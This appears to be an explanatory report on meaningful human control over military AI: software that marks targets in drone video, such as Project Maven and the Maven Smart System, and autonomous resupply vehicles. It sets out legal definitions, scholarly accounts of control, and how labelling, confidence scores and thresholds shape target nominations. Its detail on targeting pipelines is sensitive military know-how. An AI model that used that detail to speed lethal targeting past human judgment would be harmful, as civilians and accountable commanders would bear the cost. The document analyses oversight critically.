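# Human control over military AI that analyses drone footage and runs autonomous resupply

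## Drone video, uncrewed supply vehicles and the place of the human operator

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for two jobs that used to take many people. It searches drone video for vehicles, buildings and people that a commander might want to attack, and it does most of the navigation for uncrewed trucks, boats and aircraft that deliver food, water and ammunition. Military officials say that people remain in charge of both. How much control people have in practice depends on what the operator can see, what the system has already decided, and whether there is still time to stop it.

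### Too much video and dangerous roads

In 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the US Air Force's intelligence and surveillance chief, predicted that the service would find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". By 2012, when Air Force Magazine published *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?*, the prediction was coming true. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It* reports that General Larry James, who later held the same post, cited a forecast by the research institute RAND that the service would need over 100,000 analysts by 2016 to keep up with its surveillance platforms. The forecast covered more than video. Hiring that many analysts was unrealistic, and James concluded that machines would have to take over the monitoring.

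Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described how analysts watched drone video on screens, counted cars and people, and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. A team working around the clock analysed only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and most of the data disappeared without anyone looking at it.

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software do the counting. By Allen's account, AI experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Drone video seemed to fit. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, describing its aim as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity and then labeling the data". The software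 would make a first pass over the footage in place of three-person teams, and analysts would spend more of their time confirming what it had highlighted. They would then see mostly what the software had picked, although much of the remaining footage had gone unwatched before too.

Allen himself pointed out that the footage used to count cars can also show whether a person is taking part in hostilities, which bears on whether soldiers may lawfully attack that person. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the Maven team, and his backers meant from the start to use AI for targeting.

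The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours of battlefield video since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). One analyst watching eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need a thousand years to watch it all. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and defence companies access to an archive of more than two million hours, which grows by over five terabytes a day. Developers can use such footage to train new models.

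Supply convoys are slow and mostly keep to roads. Soldiers who carry ammunition and water over the last stretch on foot are in the open with a heavy load, so opponents attack both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts a case from Libya's second civil war, in which the government side reportedly used a Turkish attack drone, the Kargu-2, against logistics convoys and retreating fighters. The case for driverless trucks grows stronger as drones get better at spotting trucks. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the US Army, Adam Telle, ordered the service to create autonomous units in its supply formations, among others, and to speed up the fielding of resupply by watercraft by fiscal year 2028.

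### Three kinds of system

A *decision-support tool* is software that finds, ranks or recommends options, such as possible targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of Project Maven and does not itself fire weapons. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models label potential targets in live drone or satellite video, and people can check the labels.

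The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting means choosing a particular target or group of targets to attack, and engaging means attacking it. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* lets a person step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it doesn't need anyone's approval to attack.

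A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. As long as the operator keeps control of the selection, the directive allows the weapon to acquire, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target.

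Uncrewed supply trucks, and cargo drones and boats that steer themselves, are unarmed vehicles whose software controls things such as the route, the speed and where to stop. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. A self-driving truck can still run somebody over, but it has no means of selecting a person to attack.

A drone can steer itself without selecting its own targets. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing radio contact with the pilot. Operators still selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, according to Just Security.

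People disagree about where decision support ends and a weapon begins. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. The argument is strongest when the software itself selects the targets. If a person checks each label and approves each strike, "decision support" is still an accurate description, though it may be unclear how good the checking is. The official definitions are also being revised. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

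### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon's rulebook, people usually describe control by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it, so it carries on if the operator looks away. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can intervene. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category roughly matches "in the loop", and its operator-supervised category is closest to "on the loop".

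Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security compares the two accounts and concludes that militaries are reportedly running what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If so, the drone's technical abilities do not determine the operator's role, and a change of settings or standing orders could presumably alter it.

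Israel's Harpy drone is the standard example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters without its crew having to choose the particular radar. Russia's newer V2U can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without any operator control, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from the intelligence services of Ukraine, Russia's opponent in the war. The Kargu-2's use in Libya is even less clear. Some analysts call it fully autonomous there because it attacked without a data link to its operator, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The missing link alone does not prove autonomy, since an operator might have chosen the target before the link was lost.

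The same terms apply to a supply vehicle, though the decision is different. A person might approve each leg of the route, watch a map and stop the truck if it strays, or have no contact with it once it enters an area where the enemy is jamming radio.

"Human in the loop" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 directive, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does appear in American targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The revised text defines a human in the loop as one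 who "initiates actions", and says later systems are to have AI initiate actions while humans monitor. Initiating an action involves more than approving it, so an operator who accepts a target proposed by software is in the loop by the usual definition but has arguably initiated very little.

### The targeting cycle and the law of attack

A planned attack goes through roughly the same steps whoever carries it out. American officers usually list them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and call the sequence the kill chain. In plainer words, with a truck beside a farmhouse as the example:

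1. **Find.** Someone, or some piece of software, notices the truck in the video.
2. **Identify.** It may be an army truck full of shells or it may belong to the farmer, and this is the step that should settle which.
3. **Track.** The drone keeps the truck in view, so that whatever arrives later hits that truck and not another.
4. **Decide.** A commander settles whether to attack, when and with what, after weighing whom else the attack might hurt.
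5. **Strike.** A crew or a weapon carries out the attack.
6. **Assess.** Analysts look at the result, including the state of the farmhouse, and consider whether to strike again.

Software can now do much of the work of finding, identifying and tracking objects in drone footage, and each step relies on the one before. A commander may first see a truck as a labelled box on a screen. If the software mislabelled the truck at an earlier step, the box looks the same as a correctly labelled one.

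A target can also change between its approval and the attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, because the commander selected a formation that no longer exists. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for any unlawful attacks that follow.

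International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan and decide an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as the Turkish news channel Anews summarises it. Lawyers call these duties distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction depends on the second step, because nobody may attack the truck if it is the farmer's. Proportionality requires the commander to weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and not to attack if the harm would be excessive. This requires facts the video may not show, such as whether a family is indoors and how much difference the shells would make to the battle. Precautions apply throughout the cycle up to the strike. The people responsible must verify the target as far as feasible, choose means and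 timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the truck turns out to be the wrong one, which is possible only if someone can still stop the weapon.

The operator of a weapon that selects its own targets has to make much of this judgment earlier, when activating it. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where, so the judgment is about a type of target and an area of ground. The directive still requires whoever authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so in accordance with the law of war. An unarmed supply truck attacks nobody, so the rules on attack hardly apply to its driving, but its operators must still keep it from harming bystanders.

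An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and mapping for the US government, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had raised it to five thousand. Spread evenly over 24 hours, a hundred targets a day is one every 14 minutes, and five thousand is one every 17 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so each decision can take longer than that, and the figures are one official's account of capacity, not a count of strikes. But unless the number of people deciding has grown about as fast, running at that capacity means that each target gets less human attention, or that fewer of the six steps get any. The questions for any given system are therefore at which of these steps a person decides, with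 what information, and with how much time.

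## What meaningful human control requires

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a use of force. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee this, because that person may have little idea of what they are approving. Scholars and governments disagree about how much a person has to know, whether someone must judge each attack separately, and whether careful design beforehand can make up for a hurried decision later.

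### A quarrel over British doctrine

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less categorical. It described a drone that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. Detection software now does something close to this with drone video. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

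Article 36 criticised both the minister's promise and the doctrine note. It said the promise could mean very little, because a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. The note treated proportionality as a difficult problem for software to solve. Article 36 replied that nobody can say where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, so the law relies on people to make a moral judgment.

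It therefore asked for control over *individual attacks*, with three requirements:

- **Information.** Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reason why any specific object came up as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there, both at once and later.
- **Action.** A person has to start the attack with a positive action.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

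One attack may include several objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

Suppose a drone is filming the truck beside the farmhouse, in a village near the front. Detection software draws a box around the truck and labels it a military vehicle, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. The analyst knows the mission, can see the truck and the score, and can accept or reject the label. The screen does not show which features led to the label, and nobody has told the analyst how often the software mistakes farm trucks for army trucks. The analyst accepts the label after 20 seconds. A commander looks at the same marked image and approves a strike, and ten minutes later a crew fires a missile.

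People take positive action several times. Their information is incomplete, because neither the analyst nor the commander knows why the software picked this truck. Accountability depends on whether anyone recorded who accepted what.

### Roff and Moyes: four elements, applied to each attack

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) develops these requirements into a more general account for diplomats. Heather Roff is a political scientist, and Richard Moyes was the managing partner of the same campaign group. The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to indications from a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

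From there they ask what gives people control over technology in general, and arrive at four elements. Here is how the truck fares under each:

| Element | What it asks for | The truck |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | The system works as expected within known limits, fails gently, and lets its operator find out how it reached a result | Largely missing. The analyst cannot see why the software chose the label and does not know its error rate |
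| Accurate information | The user understands the intended outcome, the technology and the setting | Partly satisfied. The analyst knows the mission, but less about the software and perhaps nothing about who is in the farmhouse |
| Timely action and a chance to intervene | A person acts while the information is still current, and there is some way to step in | Satisfied if somebody looks again before the crew fires. In ten minutes a family could come out to the truck |
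| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for what they did or failed to do, and so do the organisations behind the system | Possible, if records show who accepted the label and who tested the software |

Predictability, in this account, depends on the setting as well as the software. The same detector might be predictable over a desert where only tanks are moving, but much less so over a village where farmers and soldiers drive similar trucks. Roff and Moyes add that a commander can foresee less when a system operates in more complex surroundings, over a wider area or for longer.

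They want control at three stages: before a war, when people design, buy and train with a weapon; during attacks; and afterwards, when someone has to answer for what happened. Control at one stage does not, in their view, replace control at another. Someone at the tactical level, the lowest level at which the law requires a person to judge, has to control each attack. They base this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that the drafters expected people to judge each attack separately, so a general's approval of a campaign can't replace a person's judgment about attacking a particular truck.

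This matters more when software finds many targets at once. Suppose it finds 30 trucks across a district and the analyst approves the whole list with one click. If the list counts as a single attack, one legal judgment replaces 30. The law does not settle how far apart in space or time the targets of one attack may be, and Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will lead to "attack" being defined so broadly that the duty attached to it means little. They would use the requirement of human control to prevent this, which is also why they think requiring a weapon to comply with the law isn't enough. But their reading of Article 57 is an inference about intent, and the British doctrine note had interpreted the same body of law as permitting a drone to fire without human approval.

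### Horowitz and Scharre: enough information to judge

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, examined what kind of control people have in practice by looking at how soldiers already use weapons. Their definition has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. The weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, in ways that ensure effective control.

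Horowitz and Scharre contrast two cases. In the first, which they take from the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro, a person fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on, but has no real control. In the second, a fighter pilot launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and a computer steers the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

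An analyst who relies on a machine's label may still exercise meaningful control. If the analyst has also read a report that an ammunition convoy stopped in the village an hour ago, 20 seconds may be long enough for a real judgment. An analyst who has only the box and the score is closer to the person watching the light bulb. The training component is more clearly unmet, because operators who don't know a system's error rate can hardly know its limits.

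On this account, no one person needs to know everything about a strike. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may choose the target while the pilot only carries out the mission, and each answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre say that when people rely on others for important decisions, other humans are responsible for those decisions. That works less well for the truck, because software identified it, and unless the analyst really checked the identification, no human made that decision. Somebody did decide to trust the software with it, so the question becomes whether the people who tested and fielded the software are responsible.

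Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish two views of what the requirement adds to existing law. It may be a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with the law of war. Or it may be a new rule alongside distinction and proportionality, in which case a weapon that met every existing rule could still be illegal for lack of human control. They take no side, but call the second view "maximalist" and ask what problem it solves that existing law does not. They find three candidates in the literature: nobody may be accountable when a weapon malfunctions, people may lose moral responsibility for killing, and a weapon that is lawful when it works may do enormous damage if it fails. Their example of the accountability problem is the American Patriot air defence system, which mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war and killed the pilots.

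### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on the philosophical literature on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If a phobia makes someone unable to step outside to help an injured stranger, the mechanism behind their inaction doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the machines people act through, then propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

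One condition, which they call *tracking*, is that the whole system, people and software together, must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. In their example, rain interrupts the Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. A viewer takes it for the live match, sees Federer win and switches off. Federer then wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that he won is true and well founded, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

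Applied to a method for finding out whether children are present at a target, this gives two conditionals:

- If children were present, the method would indicate that they were.
- If children were not present, the method would not indicate that they were.

The system's behaviour also has to reflect the reasons those facts give people. If there are children at the target, the commander has a reason to hold fire, and the system should behave accordingly.

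Tracking can fail unnoticed, as it did in an image classifier trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The classifier relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It seemed to work well, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Something similar could be true of the truck. Suppose that most army trucks in the training footage stood under trees, and most farm trucks stood in the open. The truck beside the farmhouse is under a tree and really is an army truck, so the label is correct and the missile hits a lawful target. Yet the software would have given a farmer's truck in the same spot the same label, so it was not tracking the difference between army trucks and farm trucks. The approvals help only if the analyst or the commander would have noticed that difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven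 accept software that works with probabilities as long as it is reliable enough for the purpose. But somebody then has to measure that reliability in conditions like those of the village, where standing under a tree may not indicate an army truck.

Their other condition, *tracing*, means that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands the system well enough to bear responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be in control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. With machines, several people make the earlier choices that lead to the outcome. A pilot who finds in an emergency that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system blocks the right manoeuvre may be responsible for not having checked beforehand. If the pilot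 had no way of checking, responsibility may lie with the engineers or inspectors.

An analyst who could have asked for the software's error rate but didn't bears some responsibility for a wrongly labelled truck. If the unit had the figures and withheld them, more of the responsibility falls on the officers who fielded the tool. If nobody measured the errors, many people may have taken part in the strike without any of them understanding it, in which case tracing fails.

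Neither condition requires a person to approve the attack at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that any number of devices and layers of software may stand between the human and the effect. In principle, a highly autonomous weapon could meet both conditions, and the strike on the truck could fail both despite its two human approvals. They also allow that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. Their account does not specify whose reasons count, and an analyst, a commander and a legislator may have quite different ones.

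### Control across the whole targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, so looking only at the moment of firing misses most of what they do. For the truck, that would mean asking who decided what counts as a military vehicle, who checked for civilians nearby and who chose the missile, as well as what the analyst did in 20 seconds.

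People who agree that control is spread out still disagree about whether that is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the scholar Roorda's proposal that following NATO's existing targeting procedures preserves meaningful control even over autonomous weapons. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell insist that a person must decide to begin each attack, close to the time it happens, and Roff and Moyes agree.

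Sharing control among several people works well when they check different things, but not when each assumes that someone else has checked. An analyst may accept the software's identification of a truck as military, expecting the commander to check more carefully, while the commander treats the analyst's acceptance as confirmation. Both have then approved the target using only information from the software.

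A 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) divided the measures for controlling autonomous weapons into limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and human supervision. The same division fits detection software. An armed force could allow the software to mark only armoured vehicles, which few civilians drive. It could use the software only where there is no civilian traffic. Or it could rely on the analyst to catch mistakes. The strike on the truck relies almost entirely on the analyst, the only one of these safeguards that gets worse with fatigue or time pressure. The other limits make the software less useful because they rule out using it in the village.

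### DiNapoli's case for a Pentagon standard

Most of the literature on meaningful human control is about weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should apply the same standard to software used before the weapons are. He is concerned with increasingly general-purpose AI, including large language models, but limits his proposal to developing, selecting and engaging targets. He makes no argument about logistics, training or administration, where he thinks AI looks less problematic, so his proposal would not cover a driverless supply truck.

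His main reason is that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover tools that help find and attack targets but aren't weapon systems themselves. In 2020 the Army tested three such tools together. TITAN compiles data from many sources, Prometheus recognises threats in that data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. Together they cover much of the process from seeing something to shooting at it.

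He also doesn't think that "human in the loop" can fill the gap, because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance. It is even harder to say which loop matters when a general-purpose system takes on several tasks at once.

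DiNapoli proposes that control of a system is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, and as supervisors who watch and correct the system. If they are less involved in one role, they need to be more involved in another.

One of DiNapoli's examples is close to the drone-video case. An analyst ordered to list ten priority targets in an area asks an AI platform for them. The analyst shapes the result by wording the request, but only appears to control it if the platform's developers don't understand how it arrives at its lists, perhaps because they tested it too little. Operators don't need to understand the code, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's laws. Testing can give developers understanding even when they can't explain the system's inner workings. DiNapoli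 compares this to Kepler, who described how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. On this view, the missing explanation on the analyst's screen in the drone-video case would matter less if the developers had tested the software on thousands of trucks in similar villages.

He uses a naval accident to show why the earlier roles matter. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew's mistakes and charged the captain and a petty officer. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made such mistakes more likely. According to press reports, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system faced any known consequences.

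The weak point in DiNapoli's account is the trade-off between roles. He accepts that a gun system that shoots down incoming mortar shells can be under meaningful control in fully automatic mode, because engineers built their judgment into it. That is plausible for mortar shells, since little about a shell in flight could make it wrong to shoot down, but it is less plausible for a truck in a village. He acknowledges that the ICRC is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation.

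DiNapoli's own argument for keeping people involved supports the same conclusion. He imagines an autonomous drone following a group of fighters through a city. It waits until the street is less crowded and then fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. The attack may well be lawful, but there were no civilians one block further on, and a person might have waited. DiNapoli argues that people have to take part because they can recognise the humanity of those on the other side, which goes beyond obeying the law. An engineer who finished work on the drone a year earlier could have written a rule about waiting, but couldn't have known what would be happening on that street.

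### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or appear to settle questions that it leaves open. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) says campaigners want to ban weapons that would select and engage targets without such control, so the scope of the ban depends on what the phrase means.

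Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" say it was deliberately left open. Article 36 (2016) maintained that it had always offered the phrase as a way of structuring the debate, and Roff and Moyes say the word "meaningful" merely indicates that policymakers still have work to do on the definition. That work had begun by 2018, when Article 36's *Shifting definitions* reported an emerging consensus that discussion should centre on the form of human control. Official alternatives are hardly more exact. American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that British policy uses "context-appropriate human involvement".

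Another reply is that the law already uses many such terms. DiNapoli cites the law professor Charlie Trumbull, who points out that the law of armed conflict requires "all feasible precautions" and leaves states to define the phrase through their practice. DiNapoli adds his own comparison with the "reasonable person", the standard courts use to decide whether someone was negligent.

The comparison with the reasonable person holds only up to a point, because courts have defined that standard by deciding many cases in public, while targeting decisions and much of the review of new weapons are mostly secret. The advocacy group Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain did not publish its legal reviews, so outsiders have few cases from which to learn what a government counts as enough control. Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022)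 was still trying to clear up an ambiguity before designers could put the idea into practice. Vagueness does less harm in a phrase that opens negotiations than in a rule that an officer has to apply. But the separate elements of meaningful human control are much less vague than the phrase; for example, whether anyone told the analyst the software's error rate is a yes-or-no question.

### Would weapons already in service fail?

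A strict definition of meaningful human control would outlaw much of ordinary warfare. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since the catapult, and that even a stone can't be recalled once thrown. At least 30 countries also had automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, which people supervise without approving each shot. They argued that a definition that rules all of this out can't show what is new about autonomy, and that states won't adopt it.

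The objection is strong against ICRAC's wording but much weaker against the other accounts. Article 36 asked only for "adequate" information. It also described how governments defend using ship-mounted missile defences and munitions that search for their own targets, by saying that the operator understands what will trigger the sensor and controls where or for how long it is active. Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene where people are too slow. Even so, DiNapoli thinks that definitions requiring some ability to intervene do not match what states do, and he leaves that condition out of his own.

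Current practice is hard to use as a standard, however. Missile defences work partly because they face, in the words of the British doctrine note, "easily distinguished targets in low clutter environments", such as a missile diving at a warship. A truck in a village isn't easily distinguished, so people's acceptance of automatic fire against missiles is weak evidence that they should accept it there.

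### Approval without judgment

The hardest problem for any of these accounts is an approval that looks right on paper. DiNapoli quotes a former operator of the gun system used against mortar shells, who described the human's part as pressing the button that authorises the weapon, in a window so short that it "starts to reach the limits" of human reaction. Pressing that button would satisfy any rule that requires only a positive action.

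The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such cases. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. But an inspector who reads the log afterwards can't tell whether the analyst studied the truck or only glanced at the box, because the click looks the same either way. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and they may sincerely believe they are exercising judgment when they do so.

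Some critics conclude that real control is unattainable. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that people in future wars will have neither the time nor the mental capacity to assess the data independently of the machine. DiNapoli replies that they don't have to, because a person can control a system without repeating its work, just as a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument.

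An analyst who sees only what the software has marked may have no way of noticing a mistake. Analysts are better placed to catch errors when they have another source to compare with the label, or when testers have established when the software goes wrong and told them. Armed forces could check for both conditions, and could also record how long analysts spend on each label and how often they reject one. If analysts accept 99 labels out of 100, however, the software may be excellent or the analysts may have stopped looking. To find out which, testers could add footage of trucks whose identity they already know and see whether analysts catch any wrong labels.

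## How drone footage becomes a target nomination

Before an analyst can accept or reject a label, other people have decided which kinds of object the software looks for, which images it learns from, and how high a detection must score for a box to appear on the screen. These choices determine much of what the analyst reviews. The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System.

### How Maven grew

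Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, using software for "object detection, classification, and alerts". Colonel Cukor, who led the team, told a conference that summer that AI would "not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three.

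*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on the project, reports that the team got its software to special forces in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the operators found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found some use for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. By the end of 2018, more than 60 sites had the software.

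Google supplied some of the early algorithms. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a commitment it dropped less than seven years later. Google's algorithms continued to support work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

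At first, units displayed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single digital map of the battlefield that showed the AI's detections. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that this idea was controversial within Cukor's own team. The data-analysis company Palantir built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System. From 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested it for targeting in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. By May 2022, the corps was using it to send Ukraine "points of interest", packages that often gave a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

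The system has since spread well beyond targeting staffs. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

### Labelled pictures and yellow boxes

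Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked at the edge of an orchard with its tubes lowered. From above, it looks much like a cargo truck.

Months before new drone footage leads to a target nomination, people label old footage to train the software. A labeller draws a box around each object in a still frame and assigns it to a class, such as "truck" or "launcher". Cukor said in 2017 that the team was starting with 38 classes, and that a large group of analysts and engineers was cleaning the data while a specialist company helped the workforce to label it. During training, the program predicts what is in each picture, compares its prediction with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, likens this to a child learning to recognise cars because a parent keeps pointing them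 out. It adds that algorithms can process more than people can, though not necessarily more accurately, and that they help only where a "definable signature" exists. A launcher with its tubes lowered under a tarpaulin may lack the signature it has when they are raised.

The labellers' decisions are hard to undo later. If the list of classes includes trucks but not launchers, the software can at best classify a launcher as a truck. If the labellers couldn't tell the two apart and guessed, the software learns from their guesses.

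While the drone is overhead, the software processes the video frame by frame and outputs rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score. A score of 0.87 means the label has an 87 per cent chance of being right only if testers have checked that labels with this score are right about that often. CSIS, drawing on public demonstrations, describes the Maven Smart System as showing potential targets in yellow boxes. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and places troops may not strike, such as schools and hospitals. The analyst sees the launcher in its yellow box and can confirm or correct the label, but doesn't see any rectangle whose score was too low to display.

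### Setting the threshold

A detection reaches the analyst only if its score meets a threshold. Lowering the threshold shows the analyst more of the real launchers, but also more farm trucks and water tankers mistaken for them, and raising it shows fewer of both.

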